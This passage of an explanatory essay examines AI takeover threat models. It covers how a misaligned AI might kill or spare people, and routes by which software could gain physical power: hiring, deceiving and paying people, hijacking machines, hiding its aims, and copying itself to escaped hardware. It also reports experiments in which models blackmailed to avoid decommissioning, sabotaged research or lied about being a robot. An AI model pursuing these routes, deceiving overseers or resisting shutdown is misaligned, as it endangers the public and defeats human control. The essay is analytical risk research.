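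Davidson and colleagues describe several ways to get such loyalty. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that answer only to him. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model that the army later buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons that nobody else can match. In each case the AI does what its controllers want, so the usual work on preventing misaligned goals wouldn't be enough to stop them.

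Whether today's problems lasted would then depend heavily on who was in charge. A dictator would have selfish reasons to want a cure for cancer, and he would lose little by sharing it. He might also end wars between countries by conquering all of them. But tyranny is one of today's problems, and persecuted minorities would have nowhere to flee. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that a world under one lasting dictator could turn out anywhere from extremely good to extremely bad. Past dictators have lost power when they died, when they lost wars or when their enforcers deserted them. AI might remove all three dangers through better medicine, an unbeatable army and enforcers that can't desert.

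This would less obviously count as disempowering humanity, because a dozen people would still control the future. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how widely people must share influence before humanity as a whole has it. For everyone outside the dozen, the main difference between a human ruler and a machine would be how the ruler treated them.

### A misaligned ruler that leaves people alive

A misaligned AI could also take over without killing everyone. Forethought imagines one that conserves *Homo sapiens* in the way people conserve giant pandas. The survivors might still lose the world they know. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that an AI could boil the oceans as its industry expanded while keeping people alive in a shelter. It could also scan their brains and run them as software, which would take even fewer resources. Preserving the Earth would take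 more resources than either option.

In a well-run shelter, nobody would go hungry or worry about rising seas, and there would be no border disputes because there would be no borders. These problems would have disappeared without anybody solving them. But everyone would be a prisoner, and people could still be cruel to each other, or ill if the AI didn't treat them.

### Hard cases for the definitions

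Suppose an AI kills everyone except ten thousand people, whom it keeps in a reserve. By Sienicki and Sienicki's definition humanity isn't extinct, but Critch and Tsimerman would call it omnicide because almost everyone has died. Only one person in 830,000 gets a place in the reserve, so someone who wants to know whether she will live can treat it as extinction. But the reserve matters to anyone who cares about humanity's distant future, because ten thousand people are probably enough to keep the species going. Geneticists estimate from modern DNA that our ancestors' effective breeding population was once about that size. The people in the reserve might get the chance to rebuild by their own labour if the AI one day stopped working, as an AI ruler does in a scenario Growiec and Prettner include.

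An AI could scan everyone's brain without asking, run the scans as software and dispose of the bodies. Sienicki and Sienicki would class this as extinction because no member of the biological species is left, though they accept that someone who counts successors as part of humanity's future would have to revise the classification. Redwood Research counts uploading as death if the person would object to it on reflection, and not otherwise. That rule works for counting outcomes that are as bad as death, but consent can't determine whether someone survives. A person uploaded against her will still survives if the software is really her, and a person who consents still dies if it is only a copy. Whether the AI in this case "kills everyone" therefore depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which philosophers have argued about for centuries.

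A comfortable population with no say is the case closest to rescue. Billions of people live long, healthy, prosperous lives, and AI systems make every important decision. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that people can delegate a great deal, as long as they could still challenge decisions, change the objectives and replace the arrangement if they wanted to. People who could do so but never choose to haven't been disempowered. If the AI has shaped what they want so that they will never choose to, it is much less clear whether they have been. Most people today have almost no influence over the world's direction either, and the parent of a child with leukaemia might gladly give up that little for a cure. This population would have very few of today's problems, but it would have lost the ability to correct whatever the AI got wrong.

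### Whether the middle would last

One defense of the two-way picture accepts that all these outcomes are possible but holds that a superintelligence would almost always lead to one extreme or the other. Levin, in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill about half of the passengers. He thinks a superintelligence would probably be powerful enough to kill everyone, or else too constrained or too well aligned to kill many people. He adds that people who expected the oceans to boil would fight the AI, and would either defeat it early or give it a reason to exterminate them.

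This is a fairly good argument that an intermediate death toll is unlikely, and Levin gives only an 8 percent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people. But a low death toll isn't the same as a rescue. His low-death group would include a bloodless coup, a slow loss of influence and a comfortable population with no say. He also groups the survival of a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions with extinction. His two clusters are broader than the two outcomes in the common argument.

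Another defence, which Forethought calls Dichotomy, concerns how good the future is rather than how many people die. It claims that almost all possible futures are either close to worthless or extremely good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that this could be true because sufficiently good civilisations might gradually converge on the best way to live. Forethought replies that a dictator could understand what is good and not care, or could avoid hearing any argument that might change his mind. Rival groups could also divide up space and use their shares very differently, which would leave the future as a whole somewhere between worthless and extremely good. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a short version of Forethought's essay, defends the weaker claim that most permanent arrangements that rule out the best futures also lose more than 90 percent of the possible value. Even if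 that is right, it is a claim about the very long run, and a sick person whom the AI cures in a mediocre future would still benefit.

Growiec and Prettner give the most direct argument that outcomes between rescue and extinction would not last. While people remain in charge, anyone who hands decisions to faster AI gains an advantage, so competition would eventually lead to an AI takeover. If a misaligned AI then rules, its demand for energy keeps growing, and it controls who gets the energy that people also need. They conclude that "in the limit" people die out. Even an AI with good goals could cause a catastrophe if its growth began to do unexpected harm and nobody could correct it.

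This supports the common argument only if two more things are true. First, the danger must not fade. If the chance of extinction were 1 percent in the first year and fell by a tenth each year after that, humanity would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Second, extinction must come soon. With a constant risk of 1 percent a year, extinction is certain in the long run, but the average wait is 100 years. Most people alive today would spend the rest of their lives in a world neither rescued nor destroyed, with whatever problems remained.

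## Why a misaligned AI might kill people, or spare them

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone while pursuing a goal that had nothing to do with people. They claim that training doesn't settle which goals an AI ends up with, and that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. People use resources, and they can interfere, for instance by building a rival AI. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect the AI to kill everyone, either as a side effect of taking resources or to prevent interference.

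An AI would need both the power to kill everyone and a reason to do it. All this assumes that it has the power. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Understanding AI's review of the book, accepts that nobody knows how to control what an AI wants, but considers the AI's supposed power the weakest part of the book's argument.

### What training leaves an AI wanting

Engineers train a modern AI by running a program that measures how far its output falls short of what they asked for, then slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside the AI to improve the next output. They don't write down its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow such a system rather than craft it. Training selects for good behaviour, but many different motives can produce the same behaviour. A customer-service AI might care about customers, or it might only want typed thanks. Either motive will make it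 helpful while it can only answer messages. With enough power, an AI that wanted thanks could get far more of them from a warehouse of computers typing "thank you" than from customers.

The book's main comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet food, because sugar supplied energy. People inherited a taste for sweetness rather than a wish for energy, and once they knew enough chemistry, they invented sweeteners with no calories. Evolution's results are also hard to predict. Understanding AI quotes a passage about the peacock's tail in which Yudkowsky and Soares say evolution would produce "a wildly different result" if it ran again in very similar circumstances.

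Evolution is an imperfect comparison because nobody was steering it. An AI company can test a model in thousands of unusual situations and retrain it if it behaves badly in some of them, whereas evolution involved no advance test of how people would behave once they had chemistry laboratories. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, another review, adds that training makes some behaviour very reliable. For example, a chatbot will answer "four" every time someone types "what's 2+2?". The reviewer was unsure, both before and after reading the book, whether anyone could shape an AI's wants well enough to keep people alive.

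The same review points out that the book barely defends its assumption that a superintelligence must have long-term goals of its own. Engineers might be able to build one that answers questions superbly and has no other goals. But AI companies are trying to build AI employees that can finish long projects alone, and an AI can't do that without pursuing a goal through one obstacle after another.

### What experiments on training have found

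Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which has tried to train one kind of misbehaviour out of its Claude models. Its researchers test models in invented dilemmas. In one, a model with instructions to serve American interests reads in the organisation's emails that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models sometimes decided to blackmail him. One reasoned that it had to act because "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so", where "do so" meant serving American interests.

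*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of preventing this in Claude Sonnet 4. The rates below are averages over tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An assistant resists very similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
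| The assistant also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of those explanations | about 85 million | 1% |
| An assistant advises people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Showing the model thousands of examples of the right action helped surprisingly little, while showing it good reasons helped a lot. In the advice examples, which look very different from the test, the assistant only talks to someone who is tempted to break a rule. Yet these examples worked as well as 28 times as much material modelled on the test, and the model trained on them did best in a broader automated audit.

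Training on close copies of a test can also hide a problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly on close copies of a blackmail test, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models would have seemed about equally safe on the blackmail test alone.

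Kutasov and colleagues also tried to teach a model what sort of character it should have. They trained it on made-up stories about admirable AIs and on documents about *Claude's Constitution*, in which Anthropic describes at length the values it wants Claude to have and admits that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to them. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents survived a later stage of training that rewards the model for good results.

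OpenAI had less success with a similar method. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, its researchers trained a model on documents that portray AIs as aligned or misaligned. The misaligned documents made the model behave worse in situations like those they described, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason through problems. In realistic chats and tasks, the choice of documents made little difference.

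Two other results bear on the claim that good behaviour in training doesn't reveal the motive behind it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents, then gave both the same final training. The models ended up with different values. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares, although the researchers had some influence over the values because they chose the documents. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind studied models that learn by imitating another model's answers. They found small sets of questions that passed on a tendency to blackmail. The tendency vanished if a different model answered those questions, but not if the researchers removed them. The researchers still don't know exactly which features of the data carry the tendency.

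Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents hadn't optimised for, in long audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also outperformed those from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But people already knew how to measure all ten failures, and nobody has a benchmark for what an AI would do after taking over the world.

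Jack Lindsey, a member of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, is gloomier about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that it "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It is also becoming harder to tell whether training has worked. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read the reasoning learn less about what the model is doing.

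Models also misbehave outside invented dilemmas. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs whose persuasive write-ups convince reviewers that they have achieved something they haven't. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that year's break-ins by Claude models partly to a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

Still, most of what current models do is fine. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks that most of them are pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones. These views are compatible because the most important situation is one in which an AI really could take over, and nobody can safely test that. The experiments are good evidence that training can instil at least some decent motives. They are much weaker evidence that those motives could be trusted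 in a system far more capable than any studied so far, and Kutasov and colleagues themselves call the alignment of superintelligent models an unsolved problem.

### Why most goals call for resources and safety

Suppose an AI wants to prove as many theorems as possible. It would want power stations, because more electricity runs more computers, and more computers prove more theorems. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off or giving it a different goal, because it would then prove fewer theorems. The same would be true if it wanted to make paper clips. These are instrumental goals, which an AI has only because they help with its other goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AIs with very different aims would share many instrumental goals, and Bostrom later developed the idea. The model that blackmailed Kyle is a small example, since it wanted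 to survive in order to carry out its instructions.

But an AI can have some reason to want power without having enough reason to seize it. Most people would like more money, but very few would risk prison to get it, and even fewer would try to conquer a country. Suppose an AI would get 60 percent of what it wants by cooperating with people, everything from a successful takeover, and nothing from a failed one. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. If its wants are modest and cooperation would satisfy 99 percent of them, the chance would have to be above 99 percent.

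This is a good reason to doubt that almost every goal leads to a takeover. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence, which might well be 99 percent sure of winning. An AI with many modest desires could also have one limitless desire, such as wanting ever more certainty that it has done its job correctly, and so still have plenty to gain from a takeover. An AI that expects its makers to replace it next week may get very little by cooperating. If it would get only 5 percent of what it wants that way, it should gamble on any plan with a better than 5 percent chance of working.

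### Why an indifferent AI might not leave people alone

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI with no interest in people would not ignore them, though people often suppose it would. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." Plants, animals and people contain energy, and an AI that collected it could build things a little sooner.

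All life on Earth stores only roughly as much chemical energy as the Sun gives off in a twenty-thousandth of a second. But Soares points out that an indifferent AI can use both the Sun and the forests, as long as it gets more energy from a forest than it spends on harvesting it. And if it surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth will freeze even if the AI never touches a tree. The Argument finds much of the book unconvincing but accepts this part, and mentions other projects that would kill everyone as a side effect, such as using up the oxygen in the atmosphere or running machines that give off enormous amounts of heat.

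People who survived a takeover could also still oppose the AI. Having built one superintelligence, they might build another with different goals, and Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill them than to watch them closely forever. A commenter on Soares's post disagrees, arguing that several superintelligent guards for each person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive, and that an AI civilisation would need similar security for its own purposes anyway.

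Understanding AI argues that people could defend themselves with copies of leading models that have different goals. An AI that aimed to take over would therefore face humans advised by the second-best AI, and would be less likely to succeed. But if it tried anyway, those advisers would give it a stronger reason to get rid of the humans early.

Cows seem to be a counterexample, since people could kill all of them and haven't. Soares replies that cows survive because nobody can yet turn the same materials into something more useful, and that their numbers may collapse once laboratories can grow meat cheaply. The number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and those that remain are alive mostly because some people like them. Soares thinks people would likewise be safe with an AI that enjoyed having them around, but engineers don't know how to build one.

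In a reply to the same post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano mainly complains that Soares gives no quantities. He guesses that letting people die would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, honouring gods they don't believe in and treating fictional characters well. If an AI gains so little by killing people, even a weak preference for keeping them alive, or for seeing them dead, would matter more than its desire for resources.

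Christiano still thought a takeover had about a 50 percent chance of killing billions. He considered a war between AIs the most likely reason for human extinction after a takeover, because a few days' head start could decide such a war even if it made no difference to the eventual total resources. An AI might also kill people because it was too weak to win without mass killing, or because it had a specific goal, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

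Soares answered that he had only meant to explain what a completely indifferent AI would do. He thinks making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Christiano thinks preferences form messily, so an AI that isn't properly aligned could easily end up caring a little about the civilisation that made it.

### What it would cost to spare people

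That disagreement is central to the notes on fatalities that Ryan Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research in 2025. He supposes that misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, and asks how many people would die. Some might die during the takeover, because killing them helps the AIs win or stay in control. Others might die afterwards as the AIs' industry expands, for example if it boils the oceans. The AIs might also have an active motive to kill people, or to change them so much that they would no longer be the same people.

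Greenblatt argues that an AI would need to give up extremely little to save people from its industrial expansion. It could build at full speed until it had enough factories to make shelters, pause while it moved everyone inside, and then resume building. He thinks this would probably delay the AI by less than a month and very likely by less than a year.

How much an AI would lose by delaying depends on how much of the universe moves out of reach in the meantime. A spacecraft that left today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now about 16.5 billion light years away. The expansion of space shortens that distance by roughly one light year every year. Because volume is proportional to the cube of distance, a year's delay loses about 1 part in 5.5 billion of the reachable volume, and a month's delay loses about 1 part in 66 billion. Greenblatt's figure, "well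 less than one billionth" of an AI's eventual resources, is therefore reasonable. Letting people keep a star afterwards would add almost nothing to the loss.

He suggests two main reasons why an AI might be willing to make such a small sacrifice. It might care about people, perhaps because humans put some weight on what other beings want and an AI could acquire a similar concern in training. Or someone else might reward it for sparing them. An AI that expects to meet aliens one day could keep people alive in case the aliens value them.

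Greenblatt also takes seriously a stranger idea called acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate might still each do what the other would like, because each can work out how the other reasons. An AI might spare people because someone who cares about people, somewhere the AI will never visit, is doing a favour for AIs like it. Soares has said that one version of the idea seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely. Greenblatt thinks the possibility of trade adds somewhat more than kindness does to the chance that an AI would care at all.

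Slight concern might still not be enough if the AI were impatient. If it valued everything 10 percent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would make it lose nearly 1 percent of everything it wanted, which is several million times more than a billionth. But an AI that impatient would also have less to gain from a long campaign to take over.

Competition could make an AI give up even more to spare people. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every month. If one stops for a month to build shelters for people, the other becomes twice as large. The first AI's share of the total falls from a half to a third, and it might never recover. Greenblatt adds that a very small priority can easily go unfulfilled even when acting on it would take few resources. People and organisations almost never handle such priorities well, although an AI in charge of a huge industrial expansion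 might be better at it.

Slight concern for people would also do little to prevent killings during the takeover. If mass murder raised an AI's chance of winning from 90 to 91 percent, it would be worth a hundredth of everything the AI hoped to gain. If the AI valued sparing people at only a billionth of that total, its concern would be ten million times too weak to prevent the killings.

### How the estimate adds up

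Greenblatt's figures all assume a takeover has happened. On the risk that the AIs' industrial expansion kills people, Redwood Research's notes give an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that such a motive isn't enough. Multiplying 85 percent by 80 percent gives a 68 percent chance that people are safe from expansion. Greenblatt also sees perhaps a 30 percent chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources, so he lowers the 20 percent to 15, which raises the result to 72 percent. Because the AIs might not want to expand quickly, he settles on roughly 75 percent. In the other 25 percent of cases a large share of people die, and in 15 percent everyone does.

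He gives the takeover a 5 percent chance of causing extinction if expansion doesn't. He puts the chance of extinction from active motives to kill people at 4 percent. Such motives might arise because AIs are trained on a lot of material about people and could develop odd preferences about them, or because someone wants to use killing humans as a threat. Adding 15, 5 and 4 gives 24 percent, which he rounds to about 25.

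In the remaining 75 percent of cases, he estimates that around 35 percent of people die. The notes don't show the steps, but his other figures lead to nearly the same number. If humanity doesn't go extinct, expansion kills about 16 percent of people on average, the takeover about 21 percent and active motives perhaps 3 percent. The chance of surviving all three is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or about 64 percent, so about 36 percent of people die.

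Extinction then contributes 25 percentage points to the total, and 35 percent of the other 75 percent adds about 26. The sum is 51 percent of everyone now alive, or about 4.2 billion deaths in a population of 8.3 billion. This is an average of cases in which everyone dies and others in which nearly everyone lives, so Greenblatt isn't predicting that half of humanity would die in any particular takeover.

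His definitions also affect the result. He counts a takeover as causing extinction if it leads to the death of the last human within 300 years, so extinction by his definition could happen long after everyone now alive would have died of old age. He also counts rewiring people's brains so that they approve of the AI as killing them.

Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort", and his estimates have changed over time. In an earlier comment on Soares's post, he gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. Together these imply a 33 percent chance of extinction given a takeover. He later lowered the 50 percent figure to about 20 percent. In a discussion under the 2025 notes, he raised the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35 percent. Most of these changes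 were not based on new experiments or discoveries, so small differences between such estimates mean very little.

### Whether slight concern would save anyone

Several readers rejected the inference that an AI that cares slightly about people would give them a small share of its resources. One commenter on the notes says that a person who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 spends her whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1 percent of it on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with people to the same universe without them and still choose another galaxy over people every time. Even a billionth of the reachable universe could be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars.

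Greenblatt replies that he meant a different kind of slight concern, in which the AI would actually give up a billionth of its resources, however large that amount was. People often behave like this. Even those who believe in maximising total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth for one more galaxy. He also asks whether humans who had spread through space would destroy a planet of aliens who only wanted to go on living there.

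His critics answer that this habit may be peculiar to humans. An AI that cared only about how matter ends up across the universe would have no reason to treat people differently from any other use of the same atoms. One commenter estimates that the matter needed to keep one person in minimal comfort for one second could instead perform about 10³⁹ computing operations, as many as all existing computers would perform in about three billion years. Greenblatt accepts that an AI with such goals would spare nobody, but he doesn't think it's obvious that advanced AIs would have them.

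The reply fixes the logic of his argument but makes the 85 percent figure harder to defend. That figure has to be the chance of one particular kind of caring, or of a trade with the same effect. Learning from human writing doesn't show that AIs would acquire that kind of caring rather than a weak preference that they always overrule.

Even an AI that set aside resources might not spend them on the people alive now. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a bit about something roughly like humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation. Another commenter remarks that people who love pets sometimes settle for a plush toy. An AI that wanted praise from humans could run crude simulations of people who tell it "amazing work". An AI might also care about whales and chimpanzees as much as people, and then it would have to preserve whole ecosystems, which is much harder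 than building shelters.

Trade has a similar problem, because different buyers might want different things. Some aliens might pay for people to be kept alive and given their own star, while others might prefer frozen specimens or a pleasant zoo. An AI that didn't yet know who its customers were could scan everyone, store the files, and rebuild people later if someone paid. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something nearly as bad for people as death. He also thinks the AI would lose little more by keeping people alive than by storing them, because in both cases the main loss comes from the short delay while it rounds everyone up.

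A reader of the notes on Redwood's site followed the argument but gave only a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would care even a little about people. He put the chance that training would produce such concern at about 1 percent, because he thinks engineers who could create it would probably have prevented the takeover as well. Most of the rest of his estimate came from the prospect of future trade with aliens. If 12.5 percent, the middle of his range, replaces the 85 percent in Greenblatt's calculation, the chance that slight concern saves people from the AI's expansion falls from 68 percent to 10 percent. Most of the disagreement between Greenblatt and the pessimists therefore comes from their guesses about whether an AI would care at all.

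Others dispute Greenblatt's estimate for the takeover itself. He was moderately persuaded by the fact that coups usually kill a small fraction of a country's people. Several commenters on the notes object that coup leaders want a population to rule, while an AI might have no use for one. It would also have less reason to fear sanctions or public disgust once it no longer needed to trade with anyone. Greenblatt answers that early violence could provoke a response before the AI was ready, while an AI that gained power gradually might keep human allies for years and not need to kill them at the end.

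He expects weaker AIs to be more likely to kill people, because they would find it harder to ensure victory without doing so. Many independent rogue AIs would add to the danger, since only one would have to find mass death useful. Even failed attempts could kill many people.

Some people have made lower estimates than Greenblatt, who says he originally wrote the notes because someone else expected far fewer deaths and a much smaller chance of extinction. Estimates of the expected share of people killed therefore range from well below half to nearly everyone, and most of the people making them agree that a misaligned AI could take over.

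Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements of this kind should change few decisions. He writes that someone who concludes a takeover would kill 25 percent of people on average, rather than 90 percent, probably shouldn't act differently. Humans would lose control of the future in either case. Christiano similarly finds the chance that billions die unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 percent.

The difference does matter to the claim that a misaligned AI kills everyone. By Greenblatt's estimate, that claim would be false in about three out of four takeovers. The difference also matters to people who care more about their families than about distant galaxies, as a commenter on Soares's post argued. He compared overstating the danger to telling the public that missing a climate target will soon kill everyone. Someone who believes she is certain to die may decide there is no point in preparing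 for anything else. She would have much less reason to think so if she had a good chance of surviving.

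## How an AI without a body could act in the physical world

Greenblatt's estimates apply only after a takeover has happened. Many people doubt that one could happen at all, because an AI is software, and software can't fire a gun or lock a door. Some of them express this reasonable doubt by saying that an AGI would have no physical substrate, but that is the wrong phrase. An AI may lack a body, but every AI has a physical substrate, which is the hardware, power and cooling it runs on.

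An AI's dependence on computer hardware is mostly a weakness, because people can find the building and cut the power. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so they are almost impossible to hide. But a trained model is a file, and anyone who has the file can run it in another building with enough of the right chips. Running one copy takes a tiny fraction of the hardware that training took. People could switch off any copy they knew about, but they would have to find every copy to stop the AI.

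An AI could change the physical world without having a body. A woman who can't leave her hospital bed but has a laptop and a bank account can hire an architect and a builder to build a house on another continent, or hire someone to burn one down. Even without robots, an AI could use people, money, machines that computers already run, and institutions that follow its advice.

### People, money, machines and advice

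An AI can pay people, persuade them or deceive them. Websites already let a client hire a stranger, without meeting them, to collect a parcel or photograph a building. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it described a safety test in which the model needed someone to solve a picture puzzle of the kind websites use to keep out bots. A researcher helped it contact a worker online. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 falsely claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. Fakes have become harder to spot since then. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, US adults correctly identify images from recent AI models only 54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

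The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, published a large study of persuasion in *Science* in December 2025. About 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 AI models about more than 700 political issues. The most persuasive setup shifted people's agreement with a statement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, a large effect for one conversation. The models persuaded people mostly by supplying a lot of factual claims, and the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. But agreeing with a political statement involves no risk or sacrifice, and talking someone into committing a crime or betraying an employer is much harder.

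An AI could use money to get help from people who would never listen to an AI. A client who pays on time can get a warehouse built or a lorry driven across Europe without explaining why. An AI can't open a bank account or own a company in its own name, so it would need a person to sign for it or would have to impersonate one, and banks look for this kind of fraud. The person who signs may not know much, since plenty of people already sign papers for companies they know almost nothing about.

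Computers run pumps, power stations, cranes and trains, and an AI that controlled the computers could control the machines. In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that is thought to have wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Iran replaced the centrifuges, and the attackers never ran the plant. Breaking a machine remotely is much easier than keeping control of it, because people on site can disconnect it, repair it or operate it by hand.

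An AI could affect the physical world through advice, a route that is easy to overlook because it doesn't require breaking into anything. If a firm asks an AI which of two suppliers to use and nearly always accepts the answer, the AI is in effect making the decision. When both suppliers charge the same, it could send every contract to the one it preferred, and no single recommendation would look wrong. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition gives firms and governments a reason to rely increasingly on such advice. But the AI loses this power if people stop following its advice, and they probably will if they can see that the advice is harming them.

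### The comparison with a dictator

A dictator can do enormous harm while barely using his own body. Stalin spoke, wrote and signed orders, and other people arrested, guarded and shot his victims. An AI can also speak, write and sign orders, so lacking a body doesn't make it harmless.

But people obey dictators for reasons that might not apply to an AI. David Hume pointed out in 1741 that an emperor could drive his subjects like animals, but his guards had to believe they had reason to obey him. They might believe that he had a right to rule, or that he would win and reward them. Few people today think that a machine has a right to rule. An AI could get around this by working through a president or a company, whose staff would believe they were obeying a human. It would then depend on that human's cooperation, or on nobody finding out that the AI was in charge.

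A dictator also shares most basic interests with his followers. He needs air, food and a country to govern, so his soldiers can be fairly sure that he won't order something that kills them all. People working for an AI that wanted to cover the world's farmland with data centres would have no such assurance, and the AI would have to hide its aim from nearly all of them.

Followers can also defect. On 21 December 1989, a crowd in Bucharest booed the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu during a speech. The army changed sides the next day, and a firing squad shot him on the 25th. An AI that relied on human followers could lose power just as quickly. An AI that relied on copies of itself might not have this problem, and with enough copies it might not need to be especially clever.

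### Human-level ability in large numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He asks readers to suppose that AI systems with human-like abilities have decided to work together to overthrow humanity. He considers only whether they would succeed, and leaves their motives for later posts.

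Earlier writers such as Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that could hack almost anything, manipulate people and invent overwhelming weapons. Karnofsky thinks the danger remains even if each AI is only about as capable as a skilled person who works remotely, because there could be hundreds of millions of such AIs. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most people would be frightened of that population even though none of its members could touch anything on Earth.

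The obvious defence is to switch off the servers. Karnofsky therefore expects the AIs to behave well for a long time, while companies install them throughout the economy, and meanwhile to acquire property where nobody will shut them down. Human allies could rent it for them, so that it officially belonged to people. The AIs might win these allies with lies, threats, or a sincere promise to treat them well after taking over. They could also stay on a company's servers and pretend to do the company's work. From a base like this they could earn money and buy more computers. Eventually the base might be dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack some small countries.

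Running very few AIs wouldn't necessarily be safer. Karnofsky uses the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" for a situation in which most of the world's computing power is doing something else, so a single escaped AI would have plenty of computers to copy itself onto.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the AIs cooperate. Many people expect a balance of power instead, because different companies and governments will have different AIs. Karnofsky replies that this wouldn't help if the AIs all sided with each other against people. That is true, but he doesn't show that they would. Copies of one model would at least share whatever goals training had given them, but even 300 million copies would have no common cause if each only wanted to finish its own task. They would have every reason to work together if they all wanted the same future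 for the world.

### Counting the copies

Karnofsky estimated the number of copies by dividing the computing needed to train an AI by the computing needed to run it. He based both figures on a report by Ajeya Cotra, who had used the human brain as a guide. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy would use 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years, or it could run 317 million copies for one year. Karnofsky put the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, so there would be about one copy for every 16 of those people.

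He was too cautious in counting each copy as one worker, because copies don't sleep. A copy that runs all week works 168 hours, as many as 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so 317 million copies would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time workers.

Karnofsky's figure of 317 million copies, however, rests on guesses from 2022. He imagined one AI, trained in a single run in about 2036, with ten times as much computing power as Cotra's central estimate of what would be available by then. He also assumed that running a copy would take a tenth of the computing power in her central estimate. Using her estimate for running a copy reduces the number to 32 million. If AGI arrives several years before 2036, its makers will also have less computing power to train it. A training run of 10²⁸ operations, with Karnofsky's assumption about running a copy, gives only about 3 million copies.

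In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) projected how many AI chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027, based on shipments of the special memory these chips need. They multiplied this by the number of agents each chip can run, where an agent is one continuously running session of a model. Epoch AI's full report gives 33 million to 171 million agents running at a time for the most capable current models. More efficient models would allow about 1.9 billion.

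| Estimate | Hardware | Copies at a time | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | What trained one AI, used for a year | 317 million | 1.3 billion |
| Li and Bye, best models | All AI chips made in 2025–2027 | 33–171 million | 140–700 million |
| Li and Bye, efficient models | All AI chips made in 2025–2027 | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |
| One company, best models (illustration) | A tenth of those chips | 3–17 million | 14–72 million |

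Karnofsky's copies all belong to whoever created the AI, while Li and Bye count what all the world's new AI chips could run. The last row shows the case where one company owns a fifth of the chips and uses half of those for agents. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that a company like OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers in 2025, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million.

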